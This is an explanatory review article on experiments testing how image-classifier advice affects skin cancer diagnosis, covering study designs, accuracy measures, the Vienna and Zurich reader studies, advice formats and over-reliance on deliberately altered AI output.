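# Human-AI collaboration experiments in dermatology and skin cancer diagnosis

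## Skin cancer diagnosis and how reader studies test AI advice

Human-AI collaboration experiments in dermatology test whether seeing an image classifier's output changes how well people diagnose skin lesions. Most are reader studies, in which participants diagnose stored images, usually with and without AI advice, and researchers score the answers against known diagnoses. The participants range from skin cancer specialists to people with no medical training. A smaller number of experiments take place in clinics, with patients present. In *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched the literature from 2017 to 2022 and found twelve studies of clinicians working with AI assistance, eight in experimental settings and four in clinical settings.

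### The diagnostic task

Melanoma grows out of melanocytes, the pigment-producing cells of the skin, and is the skin cancer most likely to kill. Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019), in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*, cite five-year survival of up to 99% after early detection and 23% after a delayed diagnosis. But an early melanoma can look like a nevus, the ordinary mole. Doctors who remove every doubtful mole do a lot of needless surgery, but if they wait for clear signs, they miss some cancers at the stage when a simple excision would have cured them.

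Basal cell carcinoma is much more common than melanoma. It rarely spreads to other organs but destroys surrounding tissue if untreated. Actinic keratoses are scaly patches on sun-damaged skin that can progress to squamous cell carcinoma, and doctors can often treat them without surgery. A reader who correctly calls a lesion malignant may therefore still choose the wrong disease and the wrong treatment. The benign look-alikes include nevi, seborrheic keratoses, flat sun spots, small vascular growths and dermatofibromas, which are firm nodules. Some inflamed keratoses resemble melanoma so closely that doctors often biopsy them.

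Dermoscopy is examination of a lesion through a magnifying, specially lit lens that shows structures below the surface. Clinicians look for features such as a network of pigment lines, dots, streaks, vessels and blue-grey areas, and then either recognize the overall pattern or score the features against a checklist (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*). *From the Cochrane Library*, which summarizes a review of 24 studies, reports that dermoscopy raises sensitivity (the share of diseased cases called diseased) from 79% with the naked eye to 93% for basal cell carcinoma in patients examined in person. Both figures are for a fixed specificity (the share of healthy cases called healthy) of 80%.

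Clinicians untrained in dermoscopy may be no more accurate with it than without it, according to Jones, Jurascheck and colleagues (2019) in *Dermoscopy for melanoma detection and triage in primary care*. Pham and colleagues report melanoma figures from a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy reached 85.7% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity, inexperienced dermatologists 78.0% and 69.5%, and primary care physicians 49.5% and 91.3%. The primary care physicians missed about half of the melanomas but seldom raised a false alarm. The gap in sensitivity is much smaller for basal and squamous cell cancers. The University of Washington's *Who will you contact about that worrisome skin lesion?*, a summary of what appears to be the same meta-analysis, puts sensitivity at 81.4% for primary care physicians and 79.0% for dermatologists, though the dermatologists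 were more specific. How much AI advice can help therefore depends on who receives it and on the disease.

### From an image to seven probabilities

The classifiers in these experiments are mostly convolutional neural networks. Such a network takes the colour values of an image's pixels, passes them through many layers of numerical filters, and outputs one raw score for each diagnosis on its list. During training, developers feed it images with known diagnoses and gradually adjust the filters so that the right diagnosis scores higher.

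The raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. For a network with seven diagnoses:

p(k) = e^(score of k) / [e^(score of 1) + e^(score of 2) + … + e^(score of 7)]

Suppose a network gives melanoma a score of 3, nevus 2, benign keratosis 1 and the other four diagnoses 0. Raising e to each score gives about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and four 1s, which sum to 34.2. Dividing each result by this sum gives melanoma 59%, nevus 22%, benign keratosis 8% and each of the others 3%. An experimenter can show the reader this whole list, called multiclass probabilities, or add up the probabilities of the cancerous categories and show a single malignancy score, here about 65%.

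The percentages always add up to 100, so a network with seven categories cannot output "none of these". Given a photograph of a rash, it would still divide the percentages among melanoma, nevus and the other five categories. A figure of 59% for melanoma also does not guarantee that 59 of 100 lesions with that figure are melanomas. Researchers need to check this on new images, and the result can change when the mix of diseases changes.

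### The HAM10000 and ISIC 2018 images

Many of the experiments use images from one public collection. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 dermoscopic images taken over twenty years at the Medical University of Vienna and at a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The images fall into seven categories, which covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions seen in daily practice at the two sites.

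| Category | What it contains | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Malignant tumour of the pigment cells, including its earliest stage | 1,113 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Common, locally destructive skin cancer | 514 |
| Actinic keratosis and intraepithelial carcinoma | Early forms or precursors of squamous cell carcinoma | 327 |
| Melanocytic nevus | Ordinary mole, in all its variants | 6,705 |
| Benign keratosis | Seborrheic keratosis, sun spots and inflamed variants | 1,099 |
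| Dermatofibroma | Harmless firm nodule | 115 |
| Vascular lesion | Angiomas and similar growths, and bleeding in the skin | 142 |

Researchers usually count the top three rows as malignant, although dermatologists disagree about whether an actinic keratosis is already a carcinoma.

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a large public archive of skin images and drew on it for the training images in its 2018 contest between algorithms. Codella and colleagues describe a separate test set of 1,512 images (later papers count 1,511), of which 316 came from institutions in Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina that had supplied no training images. Reader studies kept using these test images long after the contest, including a large Vienna experiment with 302 readers.

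The collectors excluded lesions without any pigment, lesions under nails or on mucous membranes, and blurred pictures. They also excluded cases in which the pathologist's report was ambiguous, for example one that favoured a nevus but could not exclude an early melanoma. Doctors might most want a second opinion in such cases, but experiments on these images provide little evidence about them.

### Measuring accuracy

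The usual measures all come from a table of counts. Here is an invented one, for a reader who has judged 200 lesions:

| | Reader says melanoma | Reader says benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Benign lesion | 24 | 136 | 160 |

Sensitivity is 30/40, or 75%, and specificity is 136/160, or 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, or 80%. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 166/200, or 83%. A reader who called every lesion benign would miss every melanoma but score 80% on plain accuracy, compared with 50% on balanced accuracy.

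Judging AI advice requires measuring both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the advice leads this reader to catch six more melanomas and to suspect 32 more harmless lesions. Sensitivity rises to 90%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but specificity falls to 65% and balanced accuracy to 77.5%. The reader now suspects more lesions but is no better at telling melanomas from harmless ones.

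Balanced accuracy is the share of cases in each category that a reader or algorithm classifies correctly, averaged over the seven categories. A program that labelled every HAM10000 image a nevus would be right 67% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 14%. The choice of measure also changed the ranking in the 2018 contest, where the winner had a higher balanced accuracy than the fourth-place entry (88.5% against 85.6%) but a lower plain accuracy (85.1% against 89.6%). One drawback of balanced accuracy is that it gives a missed melanoma no more weight than a missed dermatofibroma.

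### The reference standard

These numbers all depend on a reference standard, the diagnosis that a study counts as true, which comes from tissue examination, follow-up or expert agreement. Examining tissue under a microscope gives the strongest evidence, but doctors do not cut out moles that look harmless. In HAM10000, pathologists had examined tissue for 53% of the images. Many moles were counted as benign because they had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. Some benign keratoses of the face were checked with confocal microscopy, a laser technique that shows living skin in nearly cellular detail. For the remaining benign lesions, two of the dataset's authors had independently given the same unequivocal diagnosis.

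Expert agreement of that kind selects easy cases. It also makes any reader or algorithm that disagrees with the experts count as wrong, even in the occasional case where the experts are mistaken. A dermatologist's opinion can influence tissue diagnoses too. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis, and nine did not report whether the pathologists already knew what the dermatologist thought. The most doubtful arrangement is in a Swiss clinical study that Krakowski and colleagues examined. If a lesion had no tissue diagnosis, its "true" label came from the participating dermatologist's agreement with the two AI tools under test, so agreeing with the AI was correct by definition. Krakowski and colleagues used only the study's tissue-confirmed cases in their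 own calculations.

### From contests to collaboration

Until about 2019, the typical experiment compared algorithms with doctors. Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2024) collected 53 such comparisons in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*. In the pooled results, algorithms had higher sensitivity (87.0% against 79.8%) and specificity (77.1% against 73.6%) than clinicians as a whole, but performed about as well as expert dermatologists. Because doctors are likely to use such programs as advisers, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) moved away from what they called the "competitive view" and studied what people do with the output.

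### Study designs

A reader study can test AI advice by having the same person diagnose each image twice, first without AI and then with it. Nine of the twelve studies in Krakowski and colleagues' review paired answers in this way. Because each reader is compared only with themselves, differences in skill between readers don't distort the result. When the second answer immediately follows the first, researchers can also calculate the switch rate, which is how often readers change their diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice, and check whether those changes were from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

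The weakness is that a second look at an image may help even without AI. In a Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues, 60 physicians judged 100 dermoscopic images of moles and melanomas on palms and soles. Two weeks later they judged the same images with added clinical information, and after another two weeks they did so again with AI advice as well. According to Salinas and colleagues, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 79.0% and then to 86.9%. Without the middle session, the whole 12-point improvement would have been attributed to the AI, although about four points came before the physicians saw any AI advice. The experiment still doesn't fully isolate the effect of AI, because the middle session combined a second look with new information and the last session was a third look. A group that looked again without advice or new information would show how much repetition contributes. People who have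 just committed to an answer may also respond to advice differently than if they had seen it from the start.

A washout period, a gap long enough for readers to forget the images, deals with that last worry. In a Chinese study by Ba and colleagues, 18 dermatologists diagnosed 400 photographs without AI and, two months later, with it. They made each diagnosis afresh, which is closer to how they would use software that gives an instant result. But a changed answer no longer proves that the advice changed it, because people are not perfectly consistent from one month to the next. And if the session with AI always comes second, any practice gained in between makes the AI seem more helpful than it is. Randomizing the order of the sessions would remove that bias.

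In a crossed design, no participant sees the same case twice, so neither memory nor a second look can explain a difference between results with and without AI advice. Jain and colleagues, in the United States, gave 1,048 cases to two groups of primary care physicians and nurse practitioners. For each case, one group had AI advice and the other did not. The groups switched roles from case to case, so each participant had advice about half the time. The design cannot show whether advice changed a participant's mind, because nobody gives an answer before seeing the advice.

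In Argentina, Lucius and colleagues had 19 primary care physicians diagnose 35 images without AI and then 35 different images with it, with a limit of 45 seconds per image. Accuracy rose from 17% to 42%. Some of that gain may reflect easier images in the second round or growing familiarity with the task. The accuracy without AI was barely above the one in seven expected from random guessing among seven categories.

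Researchers can also test AI advice in the clinic by randomizing patients. In a Korean trial, Han and colleagues randomly assigned 295 patients with suspicious lesions to an examination with AI and 281 to one without. The doctors could touch the lesion and talk to the patient, and the groups could be compared fairly without anyone assessing the same lesion twice. But such trials need many patients to include enough cancers. If the same doctors see both groups, what they learn from the AI can also affect how they examine patients without it.

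### Why image sets differ from a clinic

In reader studies, participants diagnose from images without seeing the patient, and that alone seems to reduce accuracy. Dinnes, Deeks and colleagues (2018) found in *Dermoscopy, with and without visual inspection, for the diagnosis of melanoma* that the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number, was 4.6 times as high for dermoscopy in person as for diagnosis from dermoscopic images. AI may therefore help readers working from images alone more than it helps doctors who can examine the whole person.

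Image sets also contain a far higher proportion of cancers than most clinics see. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* includes a reader study that used ISIC 2018 test images in batches of ten, four of them malignant: two melanomas, one basal cell carcinoma and one actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma. Experimenters have a good reason for this, since readers given a realistic sample would have to assess a great many moles to see a few cancers. In primary care, however, the vast majority of lesions are benign, so the same specificity produces many more false alarms for each cancer found. Readers who have learned to expect cancer in every batch may also diagnose it more readily than they would at work.

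Running studies in a clinic only partly solves this. Nine of the eleven prospective studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed restricted enrolment to suspicious, melanocytic or pigmented lesions, which excluded many of the harmless spots seen in an ordinary consultation. Someone has usually chosen which spot to examine before such a study begins, and AI advice on that spot cannot help detect a melanoma that nobody chose.

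## Four forms of AI advice compared in 302 readers

The Vienna experiment with 302 readers tested whether the form of AI advice affects how much it helps. Tschandl and colleagues trained one network, presented its output in three ways, and added a fourth aid that summarized other people's answers. Readers diagnosed each image unaided and then again with one of the four aids. Because the three AI aids came from the same network, differences between them reflect the presentation, not the network's quality.

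### Building the four aids

The network had 34 layers and was trained on the HAM10000 images. On the ISIC 2018 test images, its balanced accuracy was 77.7% and its overall accuracy was 80.3%. Most people who had diagnosed the same images in an earlier study did worse.

The first aid showed multiclass probabilities for the seven diagnoses, and the second showed only a malignancy score.

The third aid was similar-image retrieval, also called content-based image retrieval (CBIR), which shows past images resembling the lesion, with their known diagnoses. It uses a by-product of classification. Before a network computes its seven scores, it reduces the image to a long list of numbers, called a feature vector, which records how strongly the filters responded to the image. Lesions with similar patterns tend to have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are:

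cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |A|, the length of A, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real feature vectors are much longer than the three-entry examples here. For (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0), A · B is 20 and the product of the lengths is also 20, so the similarity is 1. This is the maximum, because the second list's entries are twice as large but in the same proportions. For (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), A · B is 1 and the product of the lengths is 10, so the similarity is only 0.1.

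Tschandl and colleagues compared each test image with the HAM10000 images in this way and picked the four closest from each category. The reader saw these 28 images as thumbnails and could enlarge any of them.

The fourth aid looked like the first, with a percentage for each diagnosis, but its percentages showed how often the 511 participants in the earlier study had chosen each diagnosis for that image.

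### The readers and their task

The 302 readers came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists and social media posts of the International Dermoscopy Society, so even the general practitioners were probably more interested in dermoscopy than most of their colleagues.

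The readers used DermaChallenge, a web platform that the Medical University of Vienna designed mainly for phones and tablets. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Vienna group had already used a similar platform, with game elements, to collect diagnoses from 1,245 people. That earlier study relied on self-reported education. In the 2020 experiment with 302 readers, participants also had to complete screening tests so that the researchers could check whether their self-reported experience matched their skill.

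Readers saw images in batches of 28, four from each disease category. The published counts are consistent with each aid being paired with one image of every disease, so that a reader used all four aids within a batch. This is a strong design for comparing the aids, because the same people used each one on the same mix of diseases. It also makes plain accuracy equal to balanced accuracy, since every disease is equally common.

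The researchers kept no more than five batches per reader and dropped batches with fewer correct answers than guessing would produce. That left 512 batches and 13,428 diagnoses, or roughly eleven diagnoses per reader for each aid. Eleven are too few to measure any single reader's accuracy well, but the average over 302 readers is fairly precise.

### Only the lists of percentages helped

| Aid | Effect on correct diagnoses | Average time per answer |
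|---|---|---|
| Multiclass probabilities from the network | 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Malignancy score | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar-image retrieval | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Frequencies of earlier human answers | Improvement | 4.5 seconds |

Readers gained 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2) with multiclass probabilities. The unaided diagnosis took 5.6 seconds on average, and reading the percentages and deciding again took slightly less.

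Readers given the malignancy score or the similar images also looked twice, and they did not improve. A second look therefore cannot explain much of the 13-point gain, unless those two aids did harm that cancelled out its benefit.

The gain brought readers up to about the network's level. In a batch with equal numbers of each disease, the network alone would be expected to get 77.7% right, and readers who saw its probabilities got 77.0%. Tschandl and colleagues state that good AI support made diagnosis more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, but the individual readers' results did not show this advantage. It appeared in a separate analysis that pooled several people's answers with the network's output.

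Much of the improvement also came from one disease. Readers gained 31.5 percentage points on pigmented actinic keratoses and intraepithelial carcinomas, more than in any other category, though this estimate rests on only 43 images. (The same group later taught students a clue for this disease that they had found with heatmaps of the network.) Each category made up a seventh of the test, so this one contributed roughly 4.5 points of the 13.3-point average gain. The average gain could be quite different in a clinic where most pigmented lesions are nevi.

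Readers spent about twelve seconds longer per image with similar-image retrieval than with the percentages, and their diagnoses did not improve. They enlarged few of the 28 thumbnails, which were shown on a small screen, and enlarged fewer as they went on. Tschandl and colleagues take this as a sign that readers did not value the aid. Because readers looked so little at the thumbnails, the result doesn't show whether someone who studied them carefully would diagnose better.

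### Does the advice have to match the task?

Tschandl and colleagues attribute the results to how well each form of advice fit the task. Their readers had to choose one of seven diagnoses, and the percentages applied directly to that choice. A malignancy score, they argue, suits a yes-or-no decision such as whether to take a biopsy. Retrieval fits the task poorly because the reader must compare the pictures and infer a diagnosis from their similarities.

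The frequencies of human answers had the same format as the network's percentages, and they helped too, so the benefit did not depend on the advice coming from a computer.

The mismatch between advice and task doesn't fully explain why the malignancy score produced no gain. The score could leave some wrong diagnoses in place. If a reader mistakes a basal cell carcinoma for a melanoma, for example, a score of 90% is consistent with the wrong answer, and the reader keeps it. But some of the most common mistakes are between benign and malignant lesions, such as taking a melanoma for a nevus, and a malignancy score should help with those.

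The way readers used the score suggests a further reason. On average, their threshold for switching between a benign and a malignant diagnosis was a malignancy probability below 25%, rather than 50%. This caution is sensible because missing a cancer is worse than removing a benign mole, but the experiment counted only exact diagnoses. If a score of 30% is accurate, seven of ten such lesions are benign, and a reader who switches all of them to a malignant diagnosis will lose more correct diagnoses than they gain.

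The results with different cutoffs give some support for this. Compared with a 50% cutoff, the 17% cutoff derived from the readers' behaviour gave higher sensitivity and lay closer to the point where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is greatest. The team then applied the 17% cutoff to photographs that 93 high-risk patients had taken of their own lesions, flagging a patient if at least one image was above it. The network flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer and cleared 59.2% of the others, though the sample contained no melanomas.

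The Vienna experiment tested advice only on the seven-way diagnosis. A direct test would give the same readers both multiclass probabilities and a malignancy score, for both that diagnosis and the biopsy decision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide indirect evidence from yes-or-no tasks. They reanalysed ten earlier datasets, including one in which 37 dermatologists received benign-or-malignant advice on a biopsy question. In the five datasets where the same people had judged the same cases with and without AI, advice improved accuracy on average. Two of the five concerned skin cancer, and the others covered colonoscopy, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. Simple advice can evidently help with simple decisions, but the reanalysis cannot show that a malignancy score is the better format for biopsy decisions, because nobody received multiclass probabilities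 for the same decision.

### Experience

Inexperienced readers gained more from the probabilities, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between experience and gain was −0.18 (confidence interval −0.28 to −0.07), so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gains between readers. Part of the remaining variation is probably noise, since each reader's gain was calculated from about eleven images. The correlation might well be stronger with more images per reader.

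The least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing advice, compared with 14.7% among experts. Beginners make more mistakes, so they disagree with a good network more often and have more to correct, and their higher switch rate alone doesn't show that they are gullible. But Tschandl and colleagues found that the least experienced readers tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they seemed confident in it, which is harder to justify.

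Only 15 of the 302 readers were experts, with more than ten years of self-reported experience with dermoscopy. When these experts were unsure, advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, about as much as it raised the average for all readers, but the confidence interval is wide, from 6.3 to 20.6. When they were confident, their accuracy changed by −0.7 points, with an interval from −6.8 to 5.4, which is compatible with either a small benefit or a small harm.

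Berger and colleagues' reanalysis is somewhat more favourable for skilled readers. They divided people in each dataset into thirds by their accuracy without AI, and advice helped all three groups. Sorting people by their score on the test itself tends to understate the top third's gain, because some of them scored well by luck and would have scored lower the second time without advice. Their improvement is therefore a fairly strong result, although it pools data from several fields.

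In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2020), the Medical University of Vienna concluded from the unequal gains that developers should test an AI system with its typical users, not only as a stand-alone device.

### Confidence inferred from answering time

The researchers inferred the Vienna readers' confidence from their answering times instead of asking them about it. They counted an answer as confident if it was faster than that reader's average. By this measure, readers changed 14.7% of their confident diagnoses and 37.5% of the others.

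Answering speed is a reasonable clue to confidence, but it also depends on the image. Most readers recognize a typical angioma quickly and correctly. If readers mostly gave fast answers on easy images, advice could not have improved those answers much, however confident the readers were. A reader can also answer quickly out of haste, or slowly because of an interruption.

Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts who are highly confident should ignore AI support or not use it at all. Their data offer some support for this. When the network disagreed with them, experts changed their answer 29.8% of the time if they were confident and 53.9% if they were unsure. Since the net gain in the confident cases was close to zero, roughly as many of those changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one as the reverse. But this is thin evidence for a clinical rule, because it comes from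 15 people and a time-based measure of confidence. The rule also depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy, which it isn't for everyone. In a Swiss experiment discussed below, nine readers rated their confidence directly on a five-point scale. Eight were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. The ninth, who had the lowest accuracy of the group, averaged 3.03 when right and 3.05 when wrong.

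### How the percentages moved readers

When readers changed their diagnosis, they almost always switched to the one the network ranked first. When they kept a diagnosis that the network had not ranked first, it was usually ranked second or third. A reader who had chosen "nevus" could treat the disagreement as a close call if nevus was ranked second, but generally abandoned the diagnosis if it was ranked sixth.

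Readers also switched more often when the network assigned its top diagnosis a much higher probability than the diagnosis they had chosen. For example, a reader who had chosen nevus would be more likely to change to melanoma if the network put melanoma at 90% and nevus at 3% than if it put them at 45% and 40%. The malignancy score was also less informative because it included neither the ranking of individual diagnoses nor the gaps between their probabilities.

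The accuracy of the percentages therefore matters in its own right. Two networks could rank the diagnoses identically and still affect readers differently if one usually gave figures near 100% and the other gave more moderate ones. The evidence for this is observational, though. Large gaps tend to occur on images where the network is right, and those may also be the images where readers would doubt their first answer on a second look. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, and the gains turned into losses, so readers were responding to the numbers themselves.

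### Nine readers and six similar images

Three years later, a Zurich team reported large gains from similar-image retrieval in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023). One specialist with more than 25 years of experience and eight residents each diagnosed 100 dermoscopic images from HAM10000. After a one-day break, they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees, but this time they also saw the six most similar images with their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%, and all nine readers improved.

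The researchers had changed how the network learns. They first trained an ordinary classifier and computed a saliency map for each image, which marks the pixels that most influence the classification. They then added the map to the image as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue, and trained the network further. As in Vienna, they ranked the images by cosine similarity, using feature vectors of 1,792 numbers. Of the six images closest to a melanoma, 69% were also melanomas with the additional training, compared with 49% with ordinary retrieval.

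| | Vienna | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Similar images per case | 28, four from each category | 6, the closest from any category |
| Readers | 302 from 41 countries | 9 from one hospital |
| Share of nevi in the test | 14% | Almost 80% |
| Aided diagnosis | Same session | One day later |
| Effect of the images | No improvement | 62.2% to 84.9% correct |

The layout probably explains much of the disagreement. In Vienna, readers saw four pictures for every diagnosis regardless of the network's output, so counting them gave no information. Readers had to judge which four looked most like the lesion, which was the task they already found difficult. In Zurich, a reader could count the labelled images, and five nevi and one melanoma are much like an 83% probability of a nevus. The six images therefore gave readers something close to multiclass probabilities, which had also worked in Vienna.

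Gassner and colleagues also calculated that choosing the most frequent label among the six images, without looking at the lesion, would have been right 89.2% of the time. Only two of the nine readers beat this rule on their own set of images, and the other seven did worse.

The mix of diseases matters just as much. Both experiments asked for one of seven diagnoses, but in Zurich almost 80% of the lesions were nevi, so a reader who called every lesion a nevus would have scored nearly 80%. The unaided average was far below that because readers suspected melanoma too often. They mistook 171 non-melanoma lesions for melanoma without help and 81 with it. Correcting nevi mistaken for melanomas accounts for roughly nine of the 23 points gained. In Vienna, where only one image in seven was a nevus, the same correction would hardly have raised the average.

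However, readers missed 21 of 64 melanomas without help and 14 with it, so they did not become less suspicious in every case. Altogether, they corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed 20 correct ones to incorrect ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, most of the retrieved images supported the new wrong answer.

Gassner and colleagues suspect that earlier retrieval systems did poorly partly because users could not understand how the systems chose images. Their experiment cannot support that explanation, because the readers never saw the saliency maps. Better retrieval might have helped, but no group used the six-image layout with ordinary retrieval, so the contribution of better retrieval is unknown. No group repeated the test without aid, either. The study shows that a compact, labelled set of similar images can help, but with nine readers from one clinic, it is too small and too different from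 the Vienna experiment to show that retrieval is as good as percentages.

### A stronger model on the same platform

A later experiment on DermaChallenge tested the percentages again, this time using PanDerm. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* introduced PanDerm in 2025 as a much larger network, trained on more than two million unlabelled skin images and then adapted to specific tasks. In August and September 2024, 41 clinicians diagnosed ISIC 2018 test images with its help. For each image, they chose one of the seven diagnoses, saw PanDerm's probabilities as bars and numbers, and chose again.

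Accuracy rose from 69% to 80% overall and from 69% to 83% for melanoma. Gains varied more with experience than in 2020. Readers with low competence gained 17 points, those with medium competence 12, and the most competent 6. The researchers measured competence by how well people did on their first attempt at the platform's introductory levels, which is more informative than years of practice. Those levels were separate from the study images, so the weakest group's large gain cannot be just a rebound from bad luck on the test. However, the most competent group had only nine members and the least competent only eleven.

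PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the 80% that clinicians reached with its help. As in the 2020 experiment, showing people the probabilities brought them up to the network's level, and their own knowledge added nothing measurable. PanDerm's developers attribute this to clinicians accepting some recommendations and rejecting others, which they consider a balanced way to use AI. But if clinicians had been good at telling right advice from wrong, they would have scored higher than the network.

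The two studies are not independent, because they share a platform, a source of test images and four authors, including Philipp Tschandl and Harald Kittler. The later study tested only one format of advice, so it confirms that multiclass probabilities help but does not show that they are the best format.

### Labels, heatmaps, similar images and written explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the most recent comparison of formats, used ordinary photographs. The study randomly assigned 623 people without medical training to one of four kinds of advice, all of which included the AI's diagnosis. The basic version added only the AI's confidence level. The second added a heatmap of the areas that contributed to the result, the third similar images, and the fourth a written explanation from GPT-4V, a large language model that can process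 images. Nature Medicine has since published the study, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Each participant judged whether 12 lesions were melanomas or nevi, once with AI and once without, in an order that depended on their group. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points.

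| Format | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation had the best overall result, but its confidence interval (5.3 to 10.1 points) overlaps with that of the basic version (2.3 to 7.3). The last two columns show that, in every format, people lost 1.6 to 1.7 points from wrong advice for each point they gained from right advice. The more elaborate formats made people follow the AI more, but barely improved their ability to tell when it was right. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, every format would do net harm once the AI was right less than about 61% to 63% of the time. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* likewise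 attributes the improvement among non-experts largely to deference.

Similar images did help slightly more than the basic version here, but Xu and colleagues used a third kind of retrieval, showing only images with the diagnosis the AI had already chosen. When it predicted melanoma, every similar image was a melanoma. Such images can illustrate a diagnosis, but they do not let the viewer see that the lesion resembles a nevus just as closely. The Zurich layout could reveal a split among the nearest images, and the Vienna layout showed every alternative.

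The same researchers gave the four formats to 153 primary care physicians, who had a much harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses of their own. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. For this group, the basic version helped most, adding 25.8 percentage points, while the written explanation added 17.7, according to Digital Health Insights. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38 physicians used each format. Still, these physicians had to name the disease themselves, and seeing a name without any explanation helped them a great deal.

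## Deliberately wrong advice and who follows it

Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when one's own judgment was right. Experiments with a good classifier offer few chances to observe it. A network with 80% accuracy is wrong on only one image in five, and those images tend to be difficult, so many readers will have misdiagnosed them before seeing the advice.

Some experimenters therefore inject wrong advice by deliberately altering the AI output so that it favours an incorrect diagnosis. They can then choose how many errors each reader sees and place them on images that most readers would get right. Xu and colleagues also fixed the number of errors, but they did so by selecting images for their lay participants instead of altering the output, so the errors still fell on images that were hard for the model.

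### The 155-reader experiment

In January and February 2020, Tschandl and colleagues ran a follow-up to their 302-reader comparison in which they deliberately introduced errors into the AI's advice. Of the 155 readers, about 65 had less than a year of dermoscopy experience and 14 had more than ten years. As before, all of them made an unaided diagnosis first and then received multiclass probabilities.

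Each batch contained 17 images. Seven, one for each diagnosis, came with the network's real percentages, and two came with altered ones. The other eight were patients' photographs of their own lesions, used to study telemedicine. The team did not warn readers that some of the advice was false.

The researchers altered the advice on images for which the network had ranked the correct diagnosis first, switching the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first instead. For example, suppose the network assigns an image of a melanoma probabilities of 59% for melanoma, 22% for nevus and 3% for dermatofibroma. If the random draw picks dermatofibroma and its probability is swapped with melanoma's, the reader sees dermatofibroma at 59% and melanoma at 3%. A reader who had correctly chosen melanoma now sees it near the bottom of the list, and readers in the earlier experiment seldom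 kept a diagnosis that the network ranked so low.

The median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the real percentages and fell by 6.3 points with the altered ones. The altered percentages lowered accuracy in every experience group, including the experts, although 14 experts are too few to show how much experts lose.

Some loss was almost inevitable, because the altered advice never favoured the right diagnosis and so was much more likely to make readers worse than better. The size of the loss is more informative, but it is based on few images per person. A reader who completed one batch saw only two altered images and could change by only 0, 50 or 100 points on them. The median of 6.3 implies that many readers completed several batches, but even eight batches would include only 16 altered images.

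### Mistakes that a classifier really made

Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, used their classifier's unaltered diagnoses, including its mistakes. Twelve dermatologists from nine German university hospitals each diagnosed a different set of 100 dermoscopic images, half melanomas and half nevi, all with a biopsy result. They later saw the same images with their earlier answers, the classifier's diagnoses and its confidence. They knew the classifier was about 80% accurate.

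All twelve participants improved, and their overall accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%. Sensitivity rose from 59.4% to 74.6%, while specificity hardly changed. The classifier alone was right on 81.9% of the images.

| Before the advice | Share of images | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | Dermatologists kept their answer |
| Both wrong | 8% | Dermatologists kept their answer in 99% of cases |
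| Classifier right, dermatologist wrong | 27% | Dermatologists adopted the right answer in 46% of cases |
| Classifier wrong, dermatologist right | 10% | Dermatologists abandoned the right answer in 39% of cases |

The dermatologists were only slightly more willing to change their answers when the classifier was right, and the confidence intervals for the two rates (33% to 58% and 23% to 56%) largely overlap. The screen showed the classifier's confidence, which averaged 71.7% when it was right and 34.8% when it was wrong. The dermatologists switched more often when its confidence was high, but they still gave up about four in ten of the right answers that it contradicted.

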